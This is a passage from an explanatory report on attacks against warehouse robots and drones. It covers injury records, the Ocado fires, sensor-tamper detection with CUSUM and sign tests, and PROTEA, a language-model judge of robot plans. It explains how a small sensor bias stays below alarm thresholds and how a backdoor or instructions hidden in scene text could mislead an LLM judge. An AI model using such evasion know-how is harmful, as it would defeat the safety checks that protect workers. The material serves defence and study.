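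The second program receives the robots' observations and the list of reported cells but not the original message, so no persuasive wording in the message reaches it. Khalid and Min point out that this separation does not guarantee correct decisions, and they used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, for both programs.

The tests used a simulated warehouse of 48 by 28 cells, with fleets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 robots. The false report arrived during the first fifth of the mission. In the low-impact case, it placed single obstacles on some of the robots' routes. In the high-impact case, it placed a line of two to five obstacles on every route. A mixed case added obstacles away from the routes, and a final case sealed off some of the delivery points. Each combination of fleet size and case had 15 runs.

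Khalid and Min compared Verify-Adapt-Hold with four simpler responses:

- **Naive Replan** believes the report and plans every route around the false obstacles.
- **Verify-Min** sends a small group of inspectors while all the other robots stop.
- **Verify-All** sends every robot to inspect before it continues its job.
- **A rule-based version** assigns similar roles by a fixed rule and never revises them.

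They measured how much of the unnecessary driving each response avoided:

containment = 1 − (extra distance with the method) / (extra distance with Naive Replan)

Extra distance is how much farther the robots drive than they would have without the false report. If the fleet drives 20 extra cells when it believes the report and 5 extra cells when it uses a given method, that method's containment is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A score of 1 means no extra driving, 0 means as much extra driving as when the fleet believes the report, and a negative score means even more.

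| False report | Method | 3 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Verify-Adapt-Hold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Low impact | Verify-Min | −3.89 | −1.31 | −1.36 | −1.16 |
| High impact | Verify-Adapt-Hold | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| High impact | Verify-Min | −5.49 | −1.25 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Mixed | Verify-Adapt-Hold | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
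| Mixed | Verify-Min | −16.60 | −4.12 | −3.22 | −3.87 |

Verify-Adapt-Hold avoided at least 60% of the extra driving in every case but one. The exception was a fleet of three robots with a high-impact report. A fleet that small has no robot to spare, so sending one to inspect added more driving than going around the false obstacles.

All three other checking methods scored below zero in every case, meaning the fleet would have driven less if it had accepted the false message. Some of these scores overstate the practical loss. A robot can get round a single false obstacle with a short detour, so Naive Replan adds little distance and even a modest inspection trip produces a large negative score. The score also does not count time spent waiting or any inspection after the last delivery.

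Verify-Adapt-Hold also generally had shorter mission times, which do include waiting. Its times stayed close to an undisturbed fleet's except when the report sealed off delivery points. The rule-based version was the slowest in almost every case, because its inspectors and delivery robots got in each other's way. With 12 robots, Verify-Adapt-Hold inspected every reported cell in three of the four cases and 98% of them in the mixed case. The cells it skipped could no longer affect any delivery.

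False reports that delivery points were sealed caused the most disruption. A fleet that acted on such a report could not finish its work, because the planner could find no way to reach the goals. Verify-Adapt-Hold finished, but it sent inspectors only once the remaining jobs were blocked. It was the fastest method with 3 and 12 robots, while Verify-Min was faster with 6 and 9.

These results concern wasted driving and delay, not injuries. They also depend on every reported obstacle being false. If a pallet really had fallen into the aisle, a holding robot might drive up to it before the inspector arrived, and would need its own sensors to stop in time. Khalid and Min plan to study partly true reports, larger fleets and real robots. A hijacked inspector could also report a blocked floor as clear, so a cautious controller would have a second robot or a fixed camera confirm the finding.

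A report that a person is in an aisle needs a different response from a report of a fallen box, because someone could die if the controller ignores a true report, whereas acting on a false one would mean losing some deliveries. The controller could close the area at once and keep the other robots working while someone checks, similar to the "dead zones" that *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) proposes around a local fault.

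## What harm has been recorded, and was any of it caused by an attack?

Most injuries in automated warehouses are strains and sprains from fast, repetitive work. Robots have also crushed people, broken open dangerous goods and caught fire, and the known causes of those accidents are faults, not attacks. Attackers have halted work at warehouses with ransomware, and interference with navigation signals has apparently brought down drones. Nothing in the injury data, accident reports or attacks described below links a compromised learned controller to an injury, but such a link would be easy to miss.

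### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

The most detailed data come from Amazon, which has warehouses with and without robots and must report the injuries at each one to the US government. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) used the yearly records of 141 Amazon fulfilment centres from 2016 to 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, and 77% more non-severe ones.

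These percentages don't cancel out, because they apply to separate counts of injuries. If a conventional warehouse had 3 severe and 3 non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers, a robotic one would have 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries. The robotic warehouse would have more injuries in total, 7.1 rather than 6, but fewer severe ones.

Robots reduce severe injuries by taking over heavy lifting and long walks, which can lead to broken bones and bad falls. The work left to people is more repetitive and much faster. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), which also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, reports that people at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting", but that some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere.

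To test whether pace was the cause, Burtch and colleagues looked at busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. Let Δ be the change in injuries from an ordinary period to a busy one. S stands for sprains and strains, O for other injuries such as cuts and fractures, R for robotic warehouses and C for conventional ones. In simplified form, they calculated

(ΔS_R − ΔO_R) − (ΔS_C − ΔO_C)

The result was positive, whereas it would have been zero if busy periods had affected all injuries and all warehouses alike. Strains therefore rose more at the robotic sites than the general increase in work would explain. This supports the paper's conclusion that the faster pace accounts for at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries.

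The study covers only Amazon, which did not choose at random which warehouses would get robots, so other differences between the sites may have affected the results. The data are also several years old. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots and planned to more than double its robotic arms within the year, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

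### Amazon and its critics

Critics have reported higher rates of serious injury at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. The investigative publication Reveal found a rate 50% higher between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget. A coalition of labour unions counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at the others, according to OnLabor. Amazon objected to Reveal's definition of a serious injury and argued that the recovery time it gives injured workers had inflated the numbers, as Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) notes. Amazon later stated that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and of injuries that led to lost working time in 2022, but it did not publish the rates with that statement.

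Much of the disagreement is about the word "serious". Amazon uses it mainly for injuries that make someone miss work, while the unions also count injuries that put a worker on light duty. Burtch and colleagues class light-duty injuries as non-severe. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, shows how much the definition matters, using data from reports that Amazon itself sent to the government.

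| Injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers at Amazon | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker missed work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Worker went on light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable cases | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All recordable cases | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Cases of missed work fell by more than half, which fits Amazon's report of a 70% fall worldwide in the six years to 2025. But light-duty cases rose by about a third, so the unions' combined rate of serious injuries hardly changed. The fall in missed work may partly reflect milder injuries, but Amazon may also have found lighter jobs for more of its injured workers, and the totals can't separate the two explanations. The 40% fall in severe injuries at robotic sites is uncertain for the same reason, since a strained back counts as severe if the worker stays at home but not if the worker is moved to a desk job.

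The two sides also choose different comparisons. The Strategic Organizing Center found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in Amazon's warehouses in 2024 and 3.0 in other companies' warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouse employers that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own large warehouses average 1,400. But Amazon accounts for 79% of the jobs in warehouses of that size, according to the unions, so the average for that group is mostly Amazon's own and is of little use for comparing Amazon with other companies.

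*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, accused Amazon of accepting injuries for the sake of speed. It drew on 135 interviews with workers and on an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria. That study found that injury risk fell when Amazon gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining them for slowness, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon's leaders refused to make the changes permanent.

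Amazon replied that its own economists had found Project Soteria flawed, and that injuries had fallen while deliveries got faster. It also cited a Washington state judge's ruling that the state's labour department had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling decided a narrower question than whether faster work goes with more strains across 141 warehouses. On that broader question, the study by Burtch and colleagues is better evidence than either side's totals.

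### How warehouse robots can hurt people

Strains build up over thousands of movements, but a robot can also cause an injury in a second. The energy of a moving vehicle is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A robot and load of 400 kg moving at 2 metres a second has 800 joules, about as much as an 80 kg adult running at 4.5 metres a second. Being trapped is often worse than being hit. In open space, the blow may push a person aside, but someone caught between a vehicle and a rack cannot move away, and even a slow vehicle can crush them if its motors keep pushing.

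Picking arms pose the same danger. In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea seized a technician who was checking its sensor and crushed him to death against a conveyor. According to press reports, the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box.

A robot that drops or damages its load can hurt people it never touches, and the danger depends on what the load contains. In 2018 an Amazon robot malfunctioned and tore open a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, according to Futurism's *Injuries Went Up When Amazon Deployed Warehouse Robots*. A heavy box that falls from a high shelf can also hurt someone standing outside the robot's path.

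Some warehouses use fences to keep people and robots apart. Staff still go inside to pick up fallen goods or free a stuck machine, where the fence doesn't protect them. Their safety then depends on someone having stopped the robots, or on software that sends the robots elsewhere. A hijacked robot that enters an area closed to robots, as in the plan-deviation attacks that Wardega and colleagues simulated, would be most dangerous while someone is working there.

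Managers and engineers already regard these as risks of automation. *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) draws on interviews or discussions with more than 40 specialists and visits to five warehouses. The specialists' concerns included the size of mobile machines, their closeness to staff, sensor failures and battery fires. These concerns don't show how often each kind of accident happens.

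### The Ocado fires

A battery fire can destroy far more than the robot it starts in. The British online grocer Ocado stores goods in a dense grid of stacked boxes, and robots drive across the top to lift the boxes out. Its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, had more than 500 of these robots when it caught fire in February 2019, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019).

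Investigators traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit, which set light to a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. IFSEC Global, a fire safety and security trade publication, reported that the charger was a first-generation unit at the edge of the grid. This explanation does not involve an attack.

Several failures then helped the fire spread. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* describes an official report which found that the detection system had failed and staff had turned off the sprinklers. Staff also tried to put out the fire themselves, and an hour passed before anyone called the emergency services. The fire burned for four days and destroyed the warehouse, people in nearby homes had to leave, and Ocado put the cost at £100 million.

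A fire at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, near London, in 2021 did much less damage. Ocado said it affected less than 1% of the grid, according to London South East, a financial news site. Neil Wilson, a market analyst quoted by the site, attributed the fire to a crash between three robots. He did not explain why they crashed, so the evidence on the cause is weaker than for Andover. A mechanical fault, a navigation error or a mistake in the traffic software could each cause such a collision.

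### Ransomware, signal interference and hostile control

Criminals have repeatedly halted warehouse operations with ransomware, which encrypts a company's files so the attackers can demand payment. In April 2021 an attack on Bakker Logistiek, a Dutch food distributor, left supermarkets short of packaged cheese. The company could not receive orders, and its staff no longer knew where products were in the warehouses. In October 2025 ransomware stopped orders and shipments at Askul, a Japanese office-supplies retailer with highly automated logistics centres. Askul restarted by accepting a small number of orders by fax.

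Attackers can disrupt a warehouse without entering its own network. In November 2024 ransomware hit Blue Yonder, a supplier of supply-chain software, and disrupted the warehouse systems of the British supermarket chain Morrisons. MIT's *Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of The Future* warns about this dependence on suppliers, since some robot suppliers have remote access to the systems they rent out. In all these cases the damage came from lost data and stopped work. A robot that receives no orders usually stands still, so ransomware attacks alone are a poor guide to the danger from a robot that receives false orders.

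Attacks on drones more often involve their radio and navigation signals. Both sides in the war in Ukraine routinely jam drones by drowning out these signals. Civilian cases are rarer and harder to confirm. At a light show in Hong Kong in October 2018, 46 drones fell into the harbour, and the organisers blamed jammed satellite navigation.

A fatal crash in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2012 may also have involved jamming. A Schiebel S-100, a small unmanned helicopter, crashed into its control vehicle, killing an engineer and injuring two other people. North Korea was jamming satellite navigation in the region at the time, but the helicopter could fly without satellite signals, so their loss does not fully explain the crash. Even if jamming contributed, it removed a sensor signal and did not alter a learned controller.

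The real-world incidents most like the laboratory attacks are those in which someone deliberately controls a machine's movements, but good evidence of them is scarce. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011, an Iranian engineer said that his country had guided it down with false satellite signals, which the United States never confirmed. In a clearer case, in May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around their owners' homes and shouted insults through their speakers. The intruders used the vacuums' own remote-control function and did not need to change any AI model. There were no reports of injuries, but the same kind of access to a 400 kg cart would be far more dangerous.

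### Why missing cases are weak evidence

An injury caused by an attack could easily enter the official record as an ordinary accident. US employers describe each injury on a form that covers what the worker was doing, what happened and which object caused the harm, but has no question about the software that controlled the object. A supervisor could truthfully write that a cart hit someone's ankle, whether the cause was a worn brake, a mapping error or a forged command. The forms also leave out near misses, in which a robot did something dangerous but hurt nobody.

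Some injuries may be missing from the official records. The Senate HELP Committee suspected that Amazon's on-site first-aid centres kept injuries out of the official count by delaying outside treatment. Amazon denies this and says a government inspection of its records found only small clerical errors.

Even a careful investigator could miss an attack without the right data. After an action-space attack, the robot's log might show the correct command, and only a separate record of what the motors received would reveal the change. The log itself might also be lost, because an intruder with root access could delete it, the robot might overwrite it within hours, or a fire could destroy it. An investigator who finds a worn part that could explain the accident has little reason to look further.

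Companies that find an attack may keep it private to protect customers' trust or because of a lawsuit. Rodríguez García and colleagues did not record their interviews or name the companies, because technology failures and weaknesses were too sensitive a subject. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires reports to the authorities, but the public may not learn the details.

A short calculation shows how little the missing cases prove. If N injuries resulted from attacks, and each had an independent chance q of being recognised and made public, the chance of seeing no public case is

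(1 − q)^N

If there were ten such injuries and each had a 5% chance of appearing in the record, the chance that none appeared would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

Such injuries have also had little opportunity to occur, because few machines in use have a learned controller to compromise. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that these injuries have been rare recently than that they would be rare in warehouses where thousands of machines run the same model.

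### What accidents reveal about attacks

Accident reports are still useful for judging attacks because they show which failures can get past a site's protections and hurt someone. An attacker can try to reproduce those failures. For each known accident, a safety engineer can ask whether false data or altered software could cause the same sequence of events, and what would stop it if the robot's software could not be trusted.

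| Known failure | What might reproduce it | Protection outside the robot's main software |
|---|---|---|
| An arm treats a person as an object | A misleading camera image or an altered model | A gate that cuts the arm's power when someone opens it |
| Robots collide on a shared grid | False reports of which spaces are free | Collision sensors on each robot |
| A charger sets a robot alight | Altered charging limits, if software sets them | A temperature cut-out and materials that don't burn easily |
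| A robot breaks open dangerous goods | Altered gripping or lifting commands | Storage of such goods away from robots |

The middle column lists possibilities to check, not findings. The Andover investigation, for example, found an electrical fault, and other chargers may have protections that software can't change. Drones need the same check. Amazon's delivery drones have crashed after faulty sensor readings without any attack, which shows that false readings can bring down an aircraft if its software accepts them.

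How often an accident happens is a poor guide to the danger of an attack. At Andover a fire started, the detection system failed, the sprinklers were off and the emergency call came late. No attacker caused these failures, but one could cause a similar combination by waiting until the sprinklers were off for maintenance, or by disabling an alarm connected to the same network as the robots. Engineers should check whether one intrusion could defeat several protections at once, even if those protections have never failed together by accident.

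Injury totals are also a poor measure of the danger from attacks. Strains and similar disorders make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries, and an attacker would have little reason to cause them. A warehouse could halve its injury rate by slowing the work and rotating tasks without making a hijacked cart any less dangerous.

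## How can tampering be detected while a robot is running?

Monitoring software can detect some tampering by comparing a sensor's readings with predicted values or another sensor's readings, and raising an alarm when they disagree. Large, sudden errors show up within a fraction of a second. Small, steady errors are much harder to find, and an error that affects both sides of the comparison equally doesn't show up at all. If an attacker changes the robot's task instead of its measurements, every sensor reading may be correct, so the software also has to check the plan.

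### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A cart that orders its wheels to run at 1 metre a second should measure about that speed a moment later. The monitor calculates the expected reading ŷ_t from a model of the cart's motion, or takes it from a second sensor, and subtracts it from the actual reading y_t. The difference is the residual:

r_t = y_t − ŷ_t

The residual is ideally zero before an attack and nonzero afterwards, according to *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017). In practice it always varies a little, because the sensor and the prediction both contain random errors. If these errors are independent, the typical size of the residual, σ_r, follows from

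σ_r² = σ_y² + σ_ŷ²

For example, a speed sensor with noise of 0.016 m/s and a prediction with noise of 0.012 m/s give a residual with noise of 0.02 m/s.

The prediction used to check a sensor should not depend on that sensor. Suppose a parked drone receives ten false satellite positions a second, each 1 cm further away than the last. If the drone's estimator shifts its own position a fifth of the way towards each reading, the estimate follows the false signal. The residual settles at 5 cm, even though the estimate is about 6 metres wrong after a minute. A prediction based only on the inertial sensors would expose the growing gap. But this prediction becomes less accurate every second, so the monitor's alarm threshold has to rise the longer the drone goes without an outside reference.

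The same comparison can reveal an action-space attack, because the machine doesn't move as the controller's own command would predict. (ASGARD, the drone defence by Salehi and Pattabiraman, corrects the commands instead of raising an alarm.)

Engineers developed most of these methods to find broken parts. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) argues that they can reuse the methods to detect attacks, because an attack is in effect a deliberately induced fault. It also notes that earlier research concentrated on faults with a particular structure, such as a constant sensor error. An attacker can choose an error with a different structure.

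### When to raise an alarm

The simplest test looks at one reading at a time and raises an alarm if

|r_t| > c

where c is a fixed limit. Take a cart that measures its speed ten times a second, with noise of 0.02 m/s in the residual. A limit of 0.06 m/s is three times the noise, and random variation exceeds it about once in 370 readings. The cart therefore has a false alarm about every 37 seconds, and a fleet of 100 carts has nearly three every second.

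Suppose an attacker adds a steady error, or bias, of 0.05 m/s to the speed readings. The cart's software calculates position by adding up speed over time, so its position estimate is 3 metres off after a minute. Only 31% of the biased readings exceed the limit. That is usually enough to trigger an alarm within half a second, but the alarm looks like the false ones, and an operator who has learned to ignore those will probably ignore this one too. Raising the limit to 0.10 m/s cuts the false alarms to about one every two days per cart, but the test then takes about 16 seconds on average to detect the bias.

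A cumulative test uses the fact that the bias is present in every reading. It keeps a running sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + |r_t| − b)

The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The constant b allows for ordinary noise, so while the cart is working normally, most residuals are smaller than b and the sum keeps falling back to zero. The maximum stops the sum from going below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would drive it far into the negative, which could hide a later attack. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm* credits this test, known as CUSUM, to the statistician E. S. Page.

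With b = 0.03 and h = 0.5, the sum tends to fall by 0.014 per reading in normal running, because the residual's average size is 0.016 m/s. The bias of 0.05 m/s makes the sum rise by about 0.02 per reading. The sum passes 0.5 after about 25 readings, or 2.5 seconds, when the cart's position is only about 0.13 metres wrong.

| Test | False alarms per cart | Average time to notice a 0.05 m/s bias | Position error by then |
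|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, limit 0.06 m/s | Every 37 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 m |
| One reading, limit 0.10 m/s | Every two days | 16 seconds | 0.8 m |
| Cumulative, b = 0.03 and h = 0.5 | Almost never | 2.5 seconds | 0.13 m |

These figures were calculated rather than measured on a robot, and they assume that the noise follows a bell curve and that each reading's noise is independent of the last. A slipping wheel can produce a run of large residuals, which a cumulative test will add up just as it would residuals caused by an attack. An engineer therefore has to record residuals from working carts before choosing b and h.

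*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) applies a version of the test to driverless vehicles at a junction. It sets b so that the sum tends to fall in normal running, and sets the threshold according to how many false alarms the operator will accept. After an alarm, a person or a fail-safe controller takes over the vehicles, so every false alarm interrupts traffic and gives operators a reason to set the threshold high.

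### Slow drift that stays hidden

A bias of half the size, 0.025 m/s, can escape the cumulative test. The residual's average size is then 0.027 m/s, just below b, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. An alarm would typically take many hours, while the cart's position error grows by 1.5 metres a minute.

The engineer could lower b, but ordinary wheel wear limits how far. A cart calculates its speed from how fast its wheels turn and how large they are. If a wheel has worn down by 1%, a cart travelling at 2 m/s will overstate its speed by 0.02 m/s. A test strict enough to catch the attacker's 0.025 m/s would come close to raising an alarm for every cart with slightly worn wheels.

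Another approach is to look for patterns in whether the residuals are positive or negative, which the cumulative test above ignores because it uses only their size. Without tampering, about half the residuals are positive, but with a bias of 0.025 m/s, 89% are positive. That is about 18 of the 20 residuals in two seconds, and chance alone would produce 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tries.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a monitor that searches measurements for non-random behaviour to find attacks that tests on the residual's size would miss. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a running test of the residual's sign for the same purpose. A worn wheel also produces residuals that lean one way, so such an alarm shows that something is wrong with the cart but not whether anyone tampered with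 it. An attacker who knows about the test could try to make the false readings look random, which would be harder but perhaps possible.

A fixed reference limits the damage even if no alarm sounds. When a cart passes a floor marker whose location the software knows, the software can correct its estimate of the cart's position. If the cart passes a marker every 20 seconds, a hidden bias of 0.025 m/s can build up an error of no more than about 0.5 metres. Recording the size of each correction can also help reveal tampering, because a cart that needs the same half-metre correction at every marker has a persistent fault or is under ongoing attack. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) that matches its lidar readings to a map gets a similar correction almost continuously, as long as the lidar and the map are reliable.

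### Why two sensors may fail together

Cross-checking depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. Even without an attack, if two satellite-navigation receivers each fail once in 10,000 hours and just 1% of the failures have a cause that affects both, they will fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

| What the sensors share | Example | What can go wrong |
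|---|---|---|
| A signal | Two satellite-navigation receivers | A counterfeit signal misleads both |
| A computer | A wheel sensor and a camera connected to the same processor | An intruder with control of the processor alters both readings |
| A software update | Two lidars of the same model | A faulty or tampered update changes both |
| Their surroundings | A camera and a lidar on a dusty site | Dust interferes with both |

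Adding a third sensor allows a vote, in which two matching readings override the third. The vote fails if two sensors share a fault, because their matching wrong readings then override the correct one. Sensors give more protection if they work on different physical principles and connect to separate computers, such as a wheel sensor on the cart and a camera on the ceiling. Even those can share a weakness if one program processes both readings.

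### Amazon's delivery-drone crashes

An Amazon drone accident in December 2024 shows how a single software change can defeat the checks on a sensor. Two MK30 delivery drones on test flights at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to their propellers in mid-air. The first fell from 66 metres and the second, four minutes later, from 56 metres, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by SupplyChainBrain as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*. Nobody was hurt, and none of the reports suggests an attack.

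The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to a wrong altitude indication that came from a recent software update and led to a loss of engine power, according to RecallCheck's copy of the accident record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the board also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly registered a landing. A drone should stop its propellers once it has landed, so the software responded correctly to false information about the drone's state.

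The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents and reported that the update had made the drones' lidar, which measured their height, more prone to errors in rain. It described a light rain that morning, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that the board's final report found no rain in the area that day. The final report should carry more weight on the weather, so it is unclear what triggered the false readings. The accounts agree that a software update preceded the failure and that the drones acted on a wrong altitude.

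Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had removed a backup used on its previous model, the MK27. That drone had two metal prongs, called squat switches, which the ground pushes in when the drone lands. One person familiar with the design said that the MK27's software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. In mid-air, neither switch would have been pressed, so the software would have rejected a false lidar reading. Three anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes, but the NTSB's statement of the probable cause does not mention the switches.

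Amazon called the report misleading and disputed the assumption that a different system would have prevented the accident. The company said it had found other ways to do what the switches did and now used multiple sensor inputs, but it declined to describe them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March 2025. Amazon may also have stopped using the switches because the MK30 drops its packages from about 4 metres up, whereas the MK27 was designed so that it could land in customers' gardens.

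Amazon says the MK30's flight-critical systems are redundant, so that no single failure can cause a loss of control. In Pendleton, one kind of false reading was enough to bring down two aircraft. Redundant parts don't protect against a software update that changes every copy of a program, and a second drone with the same software is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

This error should have been easy to detect. A drone cannot descend 66 metres between two readings, so even a crude comparison with the inertial sensors would have produced a very large residual. But the comparison only helps if the software makes it before stopping the propellers, because a fall from 66 metres takes about 4 seconds, which is too little time for a person to notice an alarm and respond.

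Other Amazon accidents show a limit of cross-checking. If all of a drone's sensors miss an obstacle, they agree with one another, and a test for disagreement finds nothing. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, according to FLYING, and the pilots' association AOPA argued that this pointed to a systemic problem. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that another Amazon drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage during take-off in Michigan on 20 November 2026. The FAA is investigating.

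### Checking a plan before the robot acts

Residuals also cannot be used to detect a harmful task if the sensors are accurate and the robot does exactly what its software commands. MuTRAP's backdoor led a planner to cut a model hand, and that planner would have passed every test described so far. Some of the MuTRAP researchers built a check for this situation, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to judge the plan.

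The judge has to recognise harm that may depend on several steps. Pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup to a table and serving coffee in it can each look harmless, especially with other steps in between. PROTEA therefore examines the plan in order:

1. It removes objects that have nothing to do with the plan from the description of the surroundings.
2. The judge receives the next action, the state of the remaining objects and the list of earlier actions, and decides whether the action is malicious.
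3. If the judge accepts the action, another call to the language model predicts how the action will change the objects. The program stores the result for the next step.
4. If the judge rejects an action, the program stops the plan, and the planner can try again with extra restrictions.

In the bleach example, the program should record after the first step that the cup contains bleach, so the judge has this information when the robot reaches for the cup ten steps later.

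Altaweel and colleagues tested the method on HarmPlan, a collection of household plans for a simulator called VirtualHome. They started with 750 ordinary plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. The harmful steps appeared together at the start or end of a plan in the easy cases, and were separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. The finished set contains 1,438 plans, according to the *PROTEA* project page.

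They measured recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. For comparison, they also had each model judge the whole plan at once, with no filtering or memory. These are the results for three of the six models:

| Judge | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
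| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these models, PROTEA found about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but raised many more false alarms. The judges treated actions such as walking towards a bin as malicious because each action looked suspicious on its own. They also rejected wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels.

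The other three models, LLaMA 3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4, benefited more. When they judged whole plans, they missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful ones, and both the filtering and the step-by-step check lowered that share. Altaweel and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model. All six models were small or already dated by late 2026, so newer ones may need less help with long plans.

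Precision would be much lower in normal use, because harmful plans would be rare. If half of the test plans were harmful, the figures in the table imply that PROTEA stopped between 22% and 43% of the harmless ones, and the whole-plan check between 3% and 10%. At those rates, a site that ran 1,000 harmless plans a day would have at least 30 false stops with the best combination and more than 400 with the worst. Staff would soon be tempted to approve every plan without reading it. The check is also slow, taking an average of 25 seconds per plan with GPT-4o-mini and more than three minutes with Grok-3-mini.

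Household results may not carry over to a warehouse. HarmPlan covers fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost items and poisoning, but has no category for crushing someone or dropping a load on them. Altaweel and colleagues also had a real UR5e arm carry out a harmful plan to throw away a container of medicine. This showed that a robot could execute such a plan, but did not measure how often PROTEA would stop one.

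### Misleading the checker

PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the description of the robot's surroundings is correct. An attacker might make either assumption false. If a misleading image causes the perception software to label a hand as an apple, the planner and the judge both receive the wrong label, and a plan to cut the "apple" looks harmless to both. Comparing two navigation receivers has the same weakness when both rely on the same signal.

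The judge is also a language model, so it may have a backdoor or follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. For example, a false instruction on a sign in the camera's view could end up in the scene description given to the judge. Operators can reduce these risks by using a different model from the planner's and by giving the judge a fixed list of object names instead of free text. PROTEA's tests did not include either measure or any attack on the judge.

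Fixed rules are harder to defeat with persuasive language. Altaweel and colleagues point out that engineers have to write such rules carefully and that they seldom carry over to new settings, which is a serious problem in a home full of unfamiliar objects. A warehouse has fewer tasks and a known stock list, so rules such as "never lift a load over an occupied area" are more practical there, though enforcing that rule still requires reliably knowing where people are. Any plan check also depends on the software that carries out the plan, because an intruder who controls the motors can ignore an approved plan.

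### What warehouse operators monitor

There is little public evidence on whether warehouse operators look for tampering. In a robotics forum thread, *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?*, a security engineer posting as RoboticsTehnologis asked whether anyone continuously watched working fleets for abnormal behaviour, or whether security mostly ended with the initial set-up. The only reply invited the engineer to join a project on improving ROS security but did not answer the question. One thread doesn't show that operators fail to monitor their robots, since those that do may keep the details private.

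A fleet controller can use the state reports that robots send under VDA 5050 to find robots that are late or broken, but these reports would reveal a forged command only if it caused a visible problem. A security monitor would also need the residuals (the differences between predicted and measured sensor readings), the commands that reached the motors, and records of logins and software changes.

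Comparing robots could expose the slow drift that a single robot's test misses. An hour of driving produces 36,000 speed readings, and the random noise in their average is only about 0.0001 m/s, so a bias of 0.025 m/s would be obvious against the same cart's average from the day before. Wheels wear over weeks, so a sudden change in one cart suggests damage or tampering. If every cart changes on the same day, the latest software update is the first thing to check.

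Another machine should also calculate these averages, because an intruder who controls the robot's computer could report residuals of zero. Sending the raw readings to a separate server helps, though the intruder could falsify those too. Ceiling cameras, or sightings by other robots as in the HoLA method, provide evidence that a hijacked robot can't alter.

RoboticsTehnologis also asked who is responsible for a compromised robot, and whether operators treat it as a cybersecurity problem or a safety and uptime problem. The answer affects how an alarm is investigated. A maintenance team that sees a steady speed error may replace a wheel, while the IT department investigates an unusual login to the same cart. Unless someone compares the two records, both teams could close their cases without finding the attack.

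## Can a drone be trained to keep flying under attack?

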